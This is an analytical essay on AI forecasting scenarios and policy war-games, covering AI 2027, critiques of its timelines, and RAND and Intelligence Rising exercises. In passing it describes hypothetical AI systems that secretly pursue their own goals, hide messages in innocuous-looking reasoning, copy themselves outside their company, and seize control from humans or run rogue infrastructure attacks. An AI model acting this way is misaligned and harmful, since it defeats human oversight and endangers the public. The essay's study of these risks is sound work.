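A team can also follow one future in detail instead of comparing several. The best-known example for AI is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* (2025), a story about a fictional company called OpenBrain, which uses each of its AI models to help build the next one. In early 2026 its model Agent-1 makes research on algorithms 50 percent faster. Chinese spies steal the next model, Agent-2, in February 2027. A month later Agent-3 can do any coding task as well as the company's best engineer, and much faster. By the autumn OpenBrain's researchers suspect that Agent-4 is working against them but can't prove it. A whistleblower tells the press, and a committee of company and government representatives must decide whether to keep using the model while a Chinese rival is two months behind. The story then splits into a "race" ending, in which OpenBrain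 carries on and AI systems take control from humans, and a "slowdown" ending, in which humans stay in charge.

*AI 2027* states predictive accuracy as its goal, so its scenario is built from many forecasts that readers can check one by one as the dates pass.

### Writing forwards from the present

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the project, had tried the method before. For *What 2026 looks like* (2021), he wrote a history of 2022, then a history of 2023 that assumed the first had happened, and continued this way to 2026. He pointed out that most storytellers start with an ending and arrange events to reach it, while real events unfold from past to future and aren't arranged to prove a point. He admitted that he had kept some implausible steps because he couldn't think of better ones, and he expected the world to diverge quickly from his account.

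Kokotajlo's scenario diverged from events less than he expected. More than a year before ChatGPT appeared, he had predicted training runs costing $100 million, sweeping American controls on chip exports, and models that reason in writing before they answer. Scott Alexander, who later rewrote *AI 2027* in livelier prose, lists some of the earlier scenario's errors in *Introducing AI 2027*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. The export controls and AI's victory over humans at the board game Diplomacy both came in late 2022, earlier than the predicted dates of mid-2024 and 2025. The wave of AI propaganda Kokotajlo expected didn't arrive.

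The team also wrote *AI 2027* forward, one period at a time until it reached an ending, then scrapped the draft and started again. About 25 role-play exercises and comments from more than 100 people informed the result. The team wrote the race ending first and found it the most plausible. For the slowdown ending, the writers returned to the branching point and asked what would most likely leave humans in control. The second ending is therefore partly normative, and readers shouldn't treat the two as equally likely. The team says it isn't recommending either.

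The numbers for 2025 and 2026 mostly extend existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. From 2027 the story depends on feedback, with AI speeding up AI research. The team measures this speedup with a "progress multiplier". A multiplier of 1.5 means that OpenBrain learns as much about algorithms in one week with AI as it would in a week and a half without it.

| Date in the story | Model | Progress multiplier |
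|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | 1.5 |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | 3 |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | 4 |
| Autumn 2027 | Agent-4 | 50 |

The multiplier is low at first because it includes the time needed to run experiments. In March 2027, OpenBrain has the equivalent of 50,000 of the best human coders, each working at 30 times normal speed, but its algorithms improve only four times as fast as they would without AI because coding is no longer the slowest step. The multiplier jumps later, when AI also takes over choosing what to research.

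Diminishing returns limit how long a high multiplier can last. Suppose human researchers could halve the cost of training a given model every year for five to ten years before they ran out of improvements. With a multiplier of 100, AI would use up the same improvements in 18 to 37 days.

The team is much less certain about the later part of the story. It thought progress during 2027 could plausibly be about five times slower or faster than the scenario describes. The AI Futures Project's *About Us* page describes April 2027 as the last point in the scenario that feels "anywhere close to a robust prediction", because after that governments would consider extreme moves.

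### The price of detail

Suppose a scenario has ten steps and each is 90 percent likely if the earlier ones have happened. The probability of the whole scenario is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent. If each step is 80 percent likely, it falls to 11 percent. *AI 2027* has far more than ten steps, and some are very specific. For example, it describes how spies could copy Agent-2 in less than two hours from about 25 servers, taking roughly 4 percent of the model from each.

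Readers often judge a scenario more likely when it includes more detail, even though adding detail can't raise its probability. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed this in *Extensional versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). In one experiment, people read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about discrimination. Most of them judged it more likely that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement than that she was a bank teller. The first can't be more likely, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

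Some critics think people in the Linda experiment took "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist. Another of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments avoids this problem. They asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to suspend diplomatic relations in the following year. They asked another group about a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by the same suspension. The second group gave a higher probability, even though its question required both events. The invasion gave people a reason for the suspension, making it easier to imagine.

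A scenario writer supplies reasons like this throughout. Each explanation makes the next event more believable, but an uncertain explanation also makes the whole story less probable. A skilled rewrite can worsen this problem by making the story more vivid without changing the evidence.

*AI 2027* presents its story as representative of a range of similar ones. In the story, Agent-3 stops reasoning in English and uses long lists of numbers that humans can't read. *AI 2027* says that other developments could be "functionally similar for our story", such as companies training models to think in an efficient artificial language, or to produce English reasoning that looks harmless but carries hidden messages.

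The arithmetic behind this answer is sound. In an invented example, each of ten steps has a 90 percent chance of happening as written, plus a 7 percent chance of happening in another way that leads to the same next step. The general story then has a probability of 0.97¹⁰, or 74 percent, compared with 35 percent for the exact version. But a writer who decides afterwards which events were similar enough can count almost any story as correct. The team partly guards against this by naming a development that would not fit the general story. If the AI systems that first automate research still reason in mostly honest English, people would notice misaligned goals much more easily, and the story would be "importantly different and more optimistic".

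Counting similar stories together helps less with dates. In November 2025 the team added a note explaining that 2027 had been its most likely single year for AGI when it published *AI 2027*, but that its median dates were somewhat later, which many readers would not guess from the title. A forecaster could give 2027 a 15 percent chance, more than any other year, and still think AGI will probably arrive after 2030.

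The other argument for detail is that it exposes mistakes. In *AI 2027*, for example, OpenBrain's new data centers can train a model with 10²⁸ operations, which the scenario describes as a thousand times more than GPT-4. Its own figure for GPT-4 is 2 × 10²⁵, so the correct ratio is 500. Readers could not catch this error if the scenario only mentioned "much larger" models. The team offered readers $100 for each error they found, at least $250 for changing the team's mind about an important forecast, and $2,500 for a good alternative scenario. One reader built the *AI 2027 Tracker* (2026) to follow the predictions, partly because they were so specific and could turn out to be false.

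### The model behind the dates

The most important date in the story is March 2027, when OpenBrain gets its superhuman coder. The team based this date partly on METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI systems can complete, which had doubled every four months since 2024, rather than every seven as before. If the trend kept speeding up, AI systems could by March 2027 have an 80 percent success rate on software tasks that take a skilled person years. The team then factored in estimates of how much METR's tasks differ from real work.

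In June 2025 a physicist who writes under the name titotal published *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. One of the main targets was a version of the trend in which each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes four months, all the doublings that follow, however many there are, fit into 4 / (1 − 0.9) = 40 months. After 40 months the model gives an infinite task length. This makes the starting point almost irrelevant, as a calculation with a target of one working year (2,000 hours) shows:

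| Task length at the start | Doublings needed | Time if every doubling takes 4 months | Time if each doubling is 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 13 | 52 months | 30 months |
| 14 seconds | 19 | 76 months | 35 months |

AI systems that start out 64 times worse reach the target two years later if the doubling time stays constant, but only five months later if it shrinks. The date therefore depends mostly on the assumed 10 percent shrinkage and hardly at all on what AI systems could do in 2025. titotal argued that the team had little evidence for that assumption, and that the accelerating curve fitted METR's earlier data poorly.

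The team argued that later doublings should be easier than early ones, because a person who can manage a one-year project needs few extra skills to manage a two-year one. This is a good reason to expect some acceleration, but it doesn't establish how much. In July 2025 the team announced changes to its model that made the median date for a superhuman coder a year and a half later, though it still considered 2027 a serious possibility. In December it replaced a graph on the website because it had generated the original curve incorrectly.

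People involved in the forecast had also disagreed with it from the start. FutureSearch (2025), a forecasting company that helped write it, had put the wait for superhuman coders at about three times the other forecasters' estimate. The model gave December 2028, but Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, set his own median at 2030 because he suspected the model contained undiscovered errors. Sarma and colleagues recommend that influential models of this kind be tested adversarially, as climate models are. A volunteer did much of that testing for this model, two months after publication.

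The team has since built a new model, and its estimates have moved both earlier and later. Its main milestone is now an "automated coder", an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median estimate for its arrival moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project conceded that task length had "huge weaknesses" as a basis for the forecast, including strong disagreement about how much the trend would accelerate. It added two other methods, one based on AI companies' revenue and one on how much AI speeds up programmers. For the second, Kokotajlo estimates that AI currently makes programmers at leading companies twice as fast, and that an automated coder would correspond to a 20-fold speedup. The gain above normal speed therefore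 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings. He expects each doubling to take five months, or 21 months in total, which puts the automated coder in spring 2028.

Changing one estimate can move this date a long way. Anthropic's staff surveys suggest a doubling time of about 3.5 months, which would bring the date forward to late 2027. Kokotajlo's lower bound for the current speed-up, 1.04 times, would push it back to spring 2030.

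All three methods gave similar dates, which the team found "somewhat encouraging". It acknowledged that its members' existing views might have unconsciously biased their estimates. The same few people chose the estimates for each method, so the agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement between three separate teams would be. The forecasts now assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, so if governments slow it down, a later arrival than forecast won't show that the model was wrong.

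### A slower future with different assumptions

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, published *AI as Normal Technology* in the same month as *AI 2027*. By "normal" they mean that AI is comparable to electricity and the internet, which changed most of the economy over decades while people remained in control.

"AI as Normal Technology", by Narayanan and Kapoor, distinguishes between improving AI methods, turning them into useful products, and getting those products widely used. Each stage has its own delays. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they redesigned their buildings and reorganized the work, which took decades. A hospital that wants to use AI for diagnosis has to test it, train its staff and settle who is responsible for mistakes, and a better model doesn't remove those steps. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that intelligence alone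 would give AI systems power over the world. They expect more and more human work to consist of directing and checking AI, and they favor making society resilient to accidents and misuse over restricting the technology to a few trusted developers.

The two accounts disagree less about how quickly hospitals will adopt AI than about how quickly laboratories can improve it. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* distinguishes bottlenecks that slow AI progress, such as a shortage of computing power, from bottlenecks that slow automation in the rest of the economy, such as regulation and the time it takes to build factories. If both are strong, change takes decades. *AI 2027* rejects the first kind. It argues that smarter researchers can get more from the same chips, and that better algorithms account for about half of AI's growth since 2020. Most of the decisive events in the story happen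 inside one company, so slow adoption elsewhere can't prevent them.

Narayanan and Kapoor could therefore be right about most of the economy and still miss an acceleration in AI research. The evidence so far fits this. Progress has sped up inside Anthropic, while most executives surveyed had seen no effect of AI at their own firms. This split won't last if AI research becomes fully automated, because the resulting systems would either start to overcome the delays outside the laboratory or be held back by them.

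*AI as Normal Technology* is harder to grade than *AI 2027* because it describes decades without a timetable, so two years of events can provide little evidence against it. The absence of errors so far is therefore not a reason to trust it more.

### How the predictions have scored

The fullest grading comes from the team itself. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, compared numerical predictions for 2025 with what happened and estimated that progress had run at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. At half the predicted pace, a change expected within six months would take a year. The results varied widely:

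| Measure | Predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software problems | 85% by mid-2025, from 72% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualized revenue in 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Top American company's lead over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The overall figure depends on the averaging method. Seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, which mostly grew on schedule. Lifland and Kokotajlo thought a direct average would give computing too much weight, so they averaged within each category first and got between 58 and 66 percent. A direct average gives 75 percent, and the median is 84 percent. Their choice is reasonable because computing power matters to the story mainly through what AI systems can do with it, but a reader who prefers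 the direct average can fairly say that *AI 2027* did better.

The comparison with METR's task lengths has a different problem, which is that the result depends on which version of the forecast is used. Progress was 1.04 times as fast as in a central run of the original model, but only 0.66 times as fast as on the curve that the team had mistakenly published.

The estimated speed-up in AI research also scored badly, because the team lowered its estimate for early 2025 after METR's trial found that AI tools slowed experienced programmers down. By the end of 2025, the estimate had reached roughly the level the team had originally assumed for the start of the year. In a reply to a reader, the AI Futures Project said this arguably made the grade unfairly harsh, because AI's contribution had grown substantially during the year. The high starting estimate is still an error, because a scenario that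 starts with too much acceleration reaches its later stages too soon.

The team's August 2026 update put the pace at roughly 70 to 90 percent, with 75 percent as Kokotajlo's single figure. The increase from 65 percent doesn't by itself show that AI sped up, because the team had also dropped old predictions, including the mid-2025 test scores and the late-2025 computing figures, and started grading public and internal AI systems separately. Its largest error was on public attention to AI, where the survey it used showed no increase, and it wondered whether that survey was a poor measure. That may be true, but forecasters are much more likely to question the measures on which they did badly.

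Some of the story's political events have also not happened on time. In the section for mid-2026, "China Wakes Up", the Chinese leadership starts merging the country's AI research into one national effort and builds an enormous data center beside a nuclear power plant. The team calls this section "more of a miss". The story was more accurate about the gap between the two countries. In the story, China's best company is about six months behind, and an analysis the team cites found a gap of about seven months.

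Other events happened earlier than in the scenario. In the scenario, OpenBrain decides in January 2027 not to release Agent-2 because of its dangerous abilities. FutureSearch notes that Anthropic made a similar decision about its Mythos model in April 2026, although Mythos had not shown Agent-2's ability to survive and copy itself outside the company.

*Checking in on AI-2027*, an outside assessment, also found one prediction nearly correct. A model came within three percentage points of the predicted score on OSWorld, a test of operating a computer, about a month after the target date. The comparison isn't exact because it used a newer version of the test.

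The February grading left open the story's prediction that AI would make algorithm research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. In its November study of Anthropic, METR also estimated an acceleration of 1.9 times, but in benchmark scores, which reflect computing power as well as algorithms. If the extra speed came only from algorithms, they must have improved more than 1.9 times as fast as before, and Anthropic may be slightly ahead of the story, though METR's estimate is uncertain.

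The rapid part of the scenario begins in January 2027, 21 months after publication. At 65 percent of the scenario's pace, those 21 months become 32, which moves the start to December 2027. The same calculation moves events from the end of 2027 to the middle of 2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo then allowed for slower growth in computing power and research staff, and their range became mid-2028 to mid-2030.

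The conversion assumes that the later part of the story will slow down by the same proportion as the early part, and the grades can't test this. The predictions through the end of 2026 mostly extend trends that existed when the team wrote them. Later events depend on whether AI speeds up AI research enough to overcome diminishing returns. The score of 65 percent for 2025 could have occurred whether that feedback is about to fade or take off. A reader of Lifland and Kokotajlo's post raised a similar point about alignment. However accurately the team predicted revenue, nobody can yet grade the claim that Agent-4 secretly pursues its own goals.

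### Testing a policy by writing the future in which it works

A detailed scenario can also test a policy proposal. The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* asks anyone with a policy for advanced AI to write a plausible scenario in which it makes the world better. At each step, the writer asks what happens next and whether every government and company has acted in its own best interest. If someone in the scenario has an obvious reason to go against the policy but doesn't, the writer has to explain why.

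The team found a gap in its own plan while writing a scenario about what the American government should do. It wanted the United States and China to agree to pause AI development before either had a superhuman coder. But each country would gain a great deal by continuing in secret, so each would need a way to check on the other, and much of the technology for that didn't exist. The team then added, earlier in the story, an emergency program to develop it. They called it "Operation Warp Speed for Verification", after the American program that sped up Covid-19 vaccines.

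This changed both the plot and the team's priorities in the present. A writer who has to put a date on the agreement can see that verification research must begin years earlier, possibly before either government wants a pause. Someone arguing only that a pause would be good could miss this by leaving verification for the negotiators to solve.

A policy can fail the test because the writer chose a scenario that doesn't suit it. The team argues that making AI developers legally liable for harm would do little in the world of *AI 2027*, where OpenBrain must choose between trusting Agent-4 and losing its lead to China. Liability might do far more in a world where the main danger is criminals misusing commercial products. The team accepts this, and suggests asking how likely a scenario in which the policy helps is, and how contrived the story had to be to get there.

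Passing the test isn't enough to recommend a policy either, because for almost any policy, a determined writer can find one future in which it works. The team compares a scenario to the blueprint that a construction firm submits with its bid. A client should reject a bid without a blueprint, but wouldn't hire a firm just because it had one.

The team also names several drawbacks. Scenarios take longer to read than a list of principles, and people may argue about details that don't matter. Writers can become more confident while still glossing over the parts they don't understand, and they may rate a future as more likely simply because they have spent months imagining it. The team therefore recommends policies that also work in other plausible futures.

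A reader of the post objected to the question about interests because leaders often act on pride or impulse, so a story in which every government calculates correctly could be less realistic than one in which some miscalculate. A single writer also has to guess how each side would see its interests. This is partly why the team values its role-play exercises, in which different people pursue the goals of each government and company and can spoil a plan its author thought was safe.

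## Running role-play and crisis exercises

A tabletop exercise is a facilitated session in which people in assigned roles respond to a developing situation, so no single writer has to guess what every side would do. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) cites Parson's three conditions for using a game: the outcome depends on decisions by several parties, nobody has a good list of the options, and large organizations may have to work together. The forecasting researcher J. Scott Armstrong added that people should expect large changes and that the decision makers should be in conflict. A dispute between governments over automated AI research meets all five conditions. An exercise doesn't help answer whether AI research will run out of easy ideas, because that doesn't depend on what governments want. The designers have to assume an answer before anyone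 starts playing.

Exercises also vary a lot in size. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) identifies the decision game as the simplest kind. It takes an hour or two. Players read a prompt and say what they would do and why, but their answers usually don't change what happens next. Tabletop exercises take longer, and players' actions often have consequences. A full-scale wargame can last more than a week and take a year to prepare.

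### From a purpose to a report

Suppose a government wants to know how it would react if a laboratory privately told it that AI systems were doing nearly all of the laboratory's research.

The purpose of an exercise determines many of the later design choices. A government that wants to train its officials can give them a crisis with a known lesson. If it wants new ideas, it shouldn't give participants a list of options, because they will probably pick from the list. If it wants to know whether inspectors inside the laboratory would help, it needs two versions of the exercise that differ only in whether inspectors are present.

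The designers then choose the roles, and the facilitator decides what any party without a player does. If nobody plays the laboratory's safety team, for example, a document will leak only if the facilitator thinks of it. Real officials know what their departments can do but may defend current policy, while outsiders are freer to depart from it but may give orders that no ministry could carry out. Avin and colleagues found that many players had some idea of what an American president cares about, but not of what the head of an AI laboratory does, so a former laboratory employee would be a valuable recruit.

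Designers can start the scenario close to the present or years ahead. In a near-future scenario, players can rely on what they know about real politicians and institutions. A later date allows for more advanced AI, but the players or designers have to invent the politics. The designers also decide whether everyone gets the same briefing. In the example, the laboratory's players might know that their own tests of the AI had produced worrying results, while the government's players would have to ask.

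Turns can follow a script or depend on what players did earlier. With a script, every group faces the same second turn, which makes groups easier to compare. But if the laboratory's model escapes in turn 2 regardless of what the government did in turn 1, the exercise can't show whether the government's decision was a good one.

Someone also has to decide which actions succeed. At one extreme, players try whatever they like and the facilitator rules on the result. Early versions of the game Intelligence Rising worked this way, and Avin and colleagues acknowledge that outcomes depended heavily on the facilitator's "world model". If a treaty depends on three steps succeeding, a facilitator who gives each step a 70 percent chance makes the treaty 34 percent likely, while one who gives each step 50 percent makes it 12.5 percent likely, even if the players do exactly the same things.

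At the other extreme, written rules and dice decide the outcome of each action. Fixed rules make runs comparable and protect the facilitator from accusations of favoritism, but every run repeats the designers' assumptions. Free play produces more surprises, but Avin and colleagues found it hard to see patterns across games. Designers can also combine the two, as in a *matrix game*, where the umpire uses a table to weigh an action by the resources behind it. Some exercises have a *white cell*, one or more people who only rule on actions, which leaves the facilitator free to run the discussion.

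Even a facilitator who makes no rulings influences the result by choosing which questions to ask and when to move on. The debrief gives players a chance to object. In Intelligence Rising, the facilitator reveals anything that was hidden, and players then discuss what surprised them, how well they met their role's goals, and which rulings they disagreed with. The final report should include those disagreements, since a player who thinks a ruling was absurd may have found a mistake in the designers' assumptions.

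### Intelligence Rising

Intelligence Rising grew out of an unstructured role-play that researchers in Oxford and Cambridge first tried in July 2017. Gruetzemacher and colleagues date its development as a game to 2018. The game remained free-form until late summer 2019, when the team wrote the first structured version at a five-day workshop in Oxford. An online version followed in 2020. The *Intelligence Rising* page from CSER, the Cambridge research center where much of the work took place, lists five versions for different audiences, including an educational board game.

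Each free-form game had four to eight turns, each covering one or two years. In one game, three players acted as the presidents of the United States, China and the European Union. By 2035 their world had 17.1 percent unemployment, a mostly contented population with a universal basic income, and an AGI that sources gave a 25 to 75 percent chance of being safe. The facilitator decided how technology progressed and what the players' actions achieved, so the 17.1 percent figure is one person's judgment.

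Players had to be realistic without always choosing the most likely action. As a rule of thumb, about one action in ten was supposed to be one that the player thought only 10 percent likely. This is sensible because players who always chose the most likely action would produce a future with too few surprises. If each of 20 independent decisions has a 10 percent chance of going an unexpected way, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88 percent.

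The structured game has four teams, two of them governments and two of them technology companies. The version that Avin and colleagues describe had eight players:

| Team | Roles |
|---|---|
| United States | President and secretary of defense |
| China | President and minister of national defense |
| Alphabet, Google's parent company | Chief executive and head of the AI lab |
| Tencent, a Chinese technology company | Chief executive and head of the AI lab |

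Each turn starts with negotiation. Every team then commits to its moves without knowing what the others have chosen, and the facilitator resolves all the moves together. A team gets two policy actions a turn, so even a superpower has to leave some problems alone. These can be anything the players think of, such as a tariff, a spying operation or a treaty proposal. The teams' budgets and their "soft", "hard" and "cyber" power also change during play.

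Technology follows stricter rules. The game has a "technology tree", a chart showing which advances a team needs before it can attempt others. Teams divide a limited number of AI researchers between moving along the tree and developing products, in public or in secret. In the 2020 version, teams got one die for each unit of research talent they assigned to a project. Another number, "world chaos", measured global instability, including harm caused by AI.

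The success rule for those dice largely determines how fast AI progresses. Suppose a project succeeds if at least one die shows a high enough number. In this invented example, the designers are choosing between two rules:

| Dice on the project | Chance of success if a 6 is needed | Chance if a 5 or 6 is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 33% |
| 3 | 42% | 70% |
| 6 | 67% | 91% |

With three dice, a team would need 2.4 turns on average under the first rule and 1.4 under the second. If each turn represents two years, five such advances in a row would take nearly ten years longer under the first rule, a difference that no player's decision would have caused.

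### What the facilitators noticed in 43 games

Gruetzemacher and colleagues studied 43 games run between September 2020 and July 2024, totaling almost 200 hours of facilitated play. Their data came from the game's three senior facilitators. A specialist in drawing out expert judgments asked them structured questions about what decision makers most need to know, which storylines and strategies kept recurring, and how running the game had changed their own views.

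The facilitators described races that destabilized the world and international agreements that repeatedly emerged but were hard to keep robust. They thought cooperation between countries was crucial for avoiding catastrophe. Companies' interests often conflicted with those of their governments, cybersecurity was critical, and unexpected crises could abruptly change the course of AI development. Avin and colleagues had seen similar patterns in a smaller number of early structured games. Cooperation on safety was easier when it started early or when a major accident had frightened everyone. In almost all of those games, players kept spending everything they could on more advanced AI, even after earlier advances had proved dangerous.

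Some of these patterns follow from the rules. The game starts in conditions that resemble a race, and one of its stated purposes is to raise awareness of catastrophic risks. In the early structured version, teams received AI researchers to assign every turn, so a player who stopped developing AI would have been ignoring a main part of the game. The agreements are more interesting because players proposed and broke them using open-ended policy actions.

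Three people looking back over nearly four years will probably remember a dramatic betrayal better than a quiet game in which a treaty held. They can identify a pattern worth studying, but reliably estimating how often it happens requires a record made during each game. Three of the study's four authors had also helped develop the game, so they knew it in unusual detail and had an obvious reason to find it useful.

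The developers of Intelligence Rising acknowledge several limitations. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe it as primarily a teaching tool that is also useful for exploring plausible futures. Avin and colleagues note that its players are powerful people, so it gives little idea of how events look to anyone else. They also chose fast technological progress, partly because nobody can realistically role-play the politics of 2100 and partly because it made the game more dramatic. They say they point this out at every debrief. As technology advanced, players also struggled with the number of research options, and some chose at random. The developers thought this was partly an artefact of the rules but might reflect a real problem if AI progress becomes very fast.

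### RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises

RAND uses a much shorter format. Ten to 16 people spend two hours playing members of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the group of senior officials who advise the American president on security. The facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. Participants hear a briefing on a crisis 12 to 18 months in the future, discuss options prepared by their fictional staffs, and recommend what the president should do. The crisis then takes a turn that the designers wrote in advance, and the participants discuss their options and make recommendations again. Participants need no preparation, so RAND can run the same crisis with many groups.

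RAND's tabletop exercises have a lot in common with the decision games that Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe. Participants can't end the crisis by choosing well in the first turn. Girven, a member of the RAND team, says the aim is "not prediction but preparedness". By his count, the team ran nine scenarios a total of 52 times in about a year. RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* now puts the number of simulations in the hundreds.

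RAND ran the Two Moonshots scenario six times. In turn 1, American intelligence reports that China's leaders have approved a $200 billion program to build AGI within 12 months. In turn 2, a leading American company claims to have reached AGI already and asks the government for help. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) found that participants' recommendations depended on what they thought AGI was and whether they expected the first country to build it to gain a lasting advantage. Those who expected such an advantage wanted aggressive action that would bypass normal government procedures. Those more worried about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with China. Participants often favored more investment and looser energy regulation to help American companies, and some suggested giving AI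 companies access to classified data.

The officials' disagreement is probably the exercise's most useful result. Officials who draw opposite conclusions from the same briefing could argue about policy for weeks when their underlying disagreement is about a technical question. A government could ask specialists to work on that question before a crisis leaves it only two hours to decide.

In the Robot Insurgency scenario, a huge cyberattack takes over self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and parts of the water and power systems. Twenty-six people die in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, participants learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack. The agents have spread around the world and begun taking over factories, for unknown reasons.

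*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of an exercise over two months, beginning in spring 2025. Participants wanted to respond to the attack in incompatible ways. If China was responsible, many options involved preparing for a military confrontation, perhaps over Taiwan, but if a rogue AI was responsible, the United States would need China's help to shut down networks quickly. Participants therefore looked for steps that made sense in either case, such as strengthening critical infrastructure defenses and isolating data centers that the attacker might have compromised.

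They also disagreed about whether to ask civilians to help destroy dangerous machines, since some feared that vigilantes would wreck equipment the country needed. All four groups wanted a way to attack the rogue AI but didn't know what would work. Their suggestions ranged from isolating a single data center to using electromagnetic pulse weapons.

The groups had quite different mixes of participants. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former American officials, and 11 of those took part in the fourth run, which had no outside analysts. The third run had one official and 11 analysts, nine of them junior. RAND also made small changes to the scenario and the options between runs to sharpen the discussion. If the third and fourth groups reached different conclusions, it would be unclear whether the participants' experience or RAND's changes had caused the difference.

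RAND has since published results from a larger set of exercises in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026). The ten exercises, with 119 participants, were about the accidental release of a virus designed with AI. Participants gave the highest priority to better biological surveillance and early warning. They disagreed about whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on the people who might misuse them.

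### European officials and a month-by-month takeoff

RAND Europe, the British AI Security Institute and the Canadian research institute Mila ran exercises in the same format in Germany, the Netherlands and France. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes how 15 to 20 senior officials in each country played Cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model from a government-backed developer, for large-scale cyberattacks. Officials who acted against the company would have to damage a national champion and admit that their own policy had failed.

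In turn 2, a competitor released a model that anyone could download, with the same abilities and few safeguards. Governments could then no longer limit the danger by pressuring FlowGPT's developer or asking it for help. This is a good use of a second turn because it takes away the approach that the first turn encouraged officials to rely on.

Officials debated whether they faced a national crisis or a routine problem, and concluded that governments should agree beforehand on the thresholds for a crisis. They had to trust the developer's account of the risks because they could not test the model independently. They noticed that public funding could give a government leverage to demand more information. They preferred giving specific advice to the most exposed organizations over issuing a general alert.

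Participants in Two Moonshots, Robot Insurgency and the European exercises all wanted governments to be better at assessing AI for themselves. Agreement across different scenarios is more persuasive than agreement across repeated runs of the same scenario, but all three presented officials with a technical claim they couldn't check. Participants might ask for something different in a scenario where the government had excellent evaluators and still made a bad decision.

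Other Canadian planners have used a looser format. *AI National Security Scenarios*, published by the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), draws on a full day of scenario work that the think tank held with the Canadian government's Privy Council Office in spring 2025. Participants from government, universities and business spent part of the day in small facilitated groups. A full-day exercise gives people more time to question the scenario itself, but it is harder to repeat often.

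The AI Futures Project's exercise, whose earlier runs informed *AI 2027*, covers a longer stretch of events. The Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance advertised one version, the *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise*, which starts in January 2028. A leading American company has just built an AI that can work like a remote employee and code as well as the company's best engineer. Participants play the American government, the company's leadership, its safety team, China and others, and go through the following period month by month. Giving the safety team its own player allows open conflict within the company, which a single "company" player could settle privately.

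The exercise assumes that progress accelerates from its starting point. Participants can therefore use it to explore how people might handle an acceleration, but it is not evidence that one will happen in 2028 or at all.

### What a run is evidence of

A run is good evidence that a particular group of people, given a particular briefing, made certain decisions. A single run can also reveal an option or a problem that nobody had thought of. It is much weaker evidence of what real governments would do, and almost no evidence about whether the crisis will happen.

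It helps to separate what the players chose from what the designers built in. For Robot Insurgency, the division looks like this:

| Conclusion | What the designers supplied | What participants contributed |
|---|---|---|
| The government must quickly identify an attacker | An attack by an unknown party, and a question about how to respond to that uncertainty | The best responses to China and to a rogue AI exclude each other |
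| A rogue AI might be nearly impossible to stop | Agents that had already spread worldwide | Some thought shutdown switches would have to be physical parts of machines |
| The United States needs China's help | A global threat with no government behind it | The two countries should set up a private channel before a crisis |
| The government needs communications it can trust | Agents throughout the world's digital systems | One group realized that the AI had probably compromised the networks needed to coordinate a response |

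Smith and colleagues present the first conclusion as their main result, but it was hard to avoid. Only one group reached the last conclusion, even though all four had proposed responses that required large-scale coordination. Ranking the conclusions by how many groups reached them would place this one among the least important. Anyone planning for such an attack should still take it seriously, because the argument is sound and the other three groups seem to have missed it.

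The question participants are asked also limits what they can conclude. RAND set out to learn which capabilities and plans people would want, and participants asked for many of them. The exercise didn't put a price on any of the capabilities. A government with a fixed budget would learn more if players had to give something up for each capability they requested.

Repeating an exercise reduces the influence of luck and of unusual players. It doesn't correct a mistake in the design, because every run contains the same mistake. Suppose researchers want to estimate how often a race ends in an agreement. With m designs and k runs of each, the typical error of their estimate is roughly

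√(d²/m + r²/(mk))

where d is the typical error caused by a design and r is the random variation between runs. For a yes-or-no outcome, r is at most 50 percentage points. If d is 20 points, an invented figure, the results are:

| Exercises | Typical error |
|---|---|
| 40 runs of one design | 22 points |
| 400 runs of one design | 20 points |
| 4 designs, 10 runs each | 13 points |
| 8 designs, 5 runs each | 11 points |

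Running one design 400 times instead of 40 barely reduces the error, but spreading the original 40 runs over eight designs halves it. The formula applies only if the errors in different designs are unrelated. Eight designs by one team will probably share some of that team's beliefs, so it is better to have different teams write them. Using different teams still won't remove an error they all share, such as wrongly assuming that AI progress will be fast.

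RAND plans a version of this remedy. Smith and colleagues propose rerunning Robot Insurgency with participants able to identify the attacker quickly, or with better-protected infrastructure. If participants who know the attacker's identity still can't agree on a response, faster identification is less valuable than the first four runs suggested. The comparison would be most convincing if RAND randomly assigned participants to the versions.

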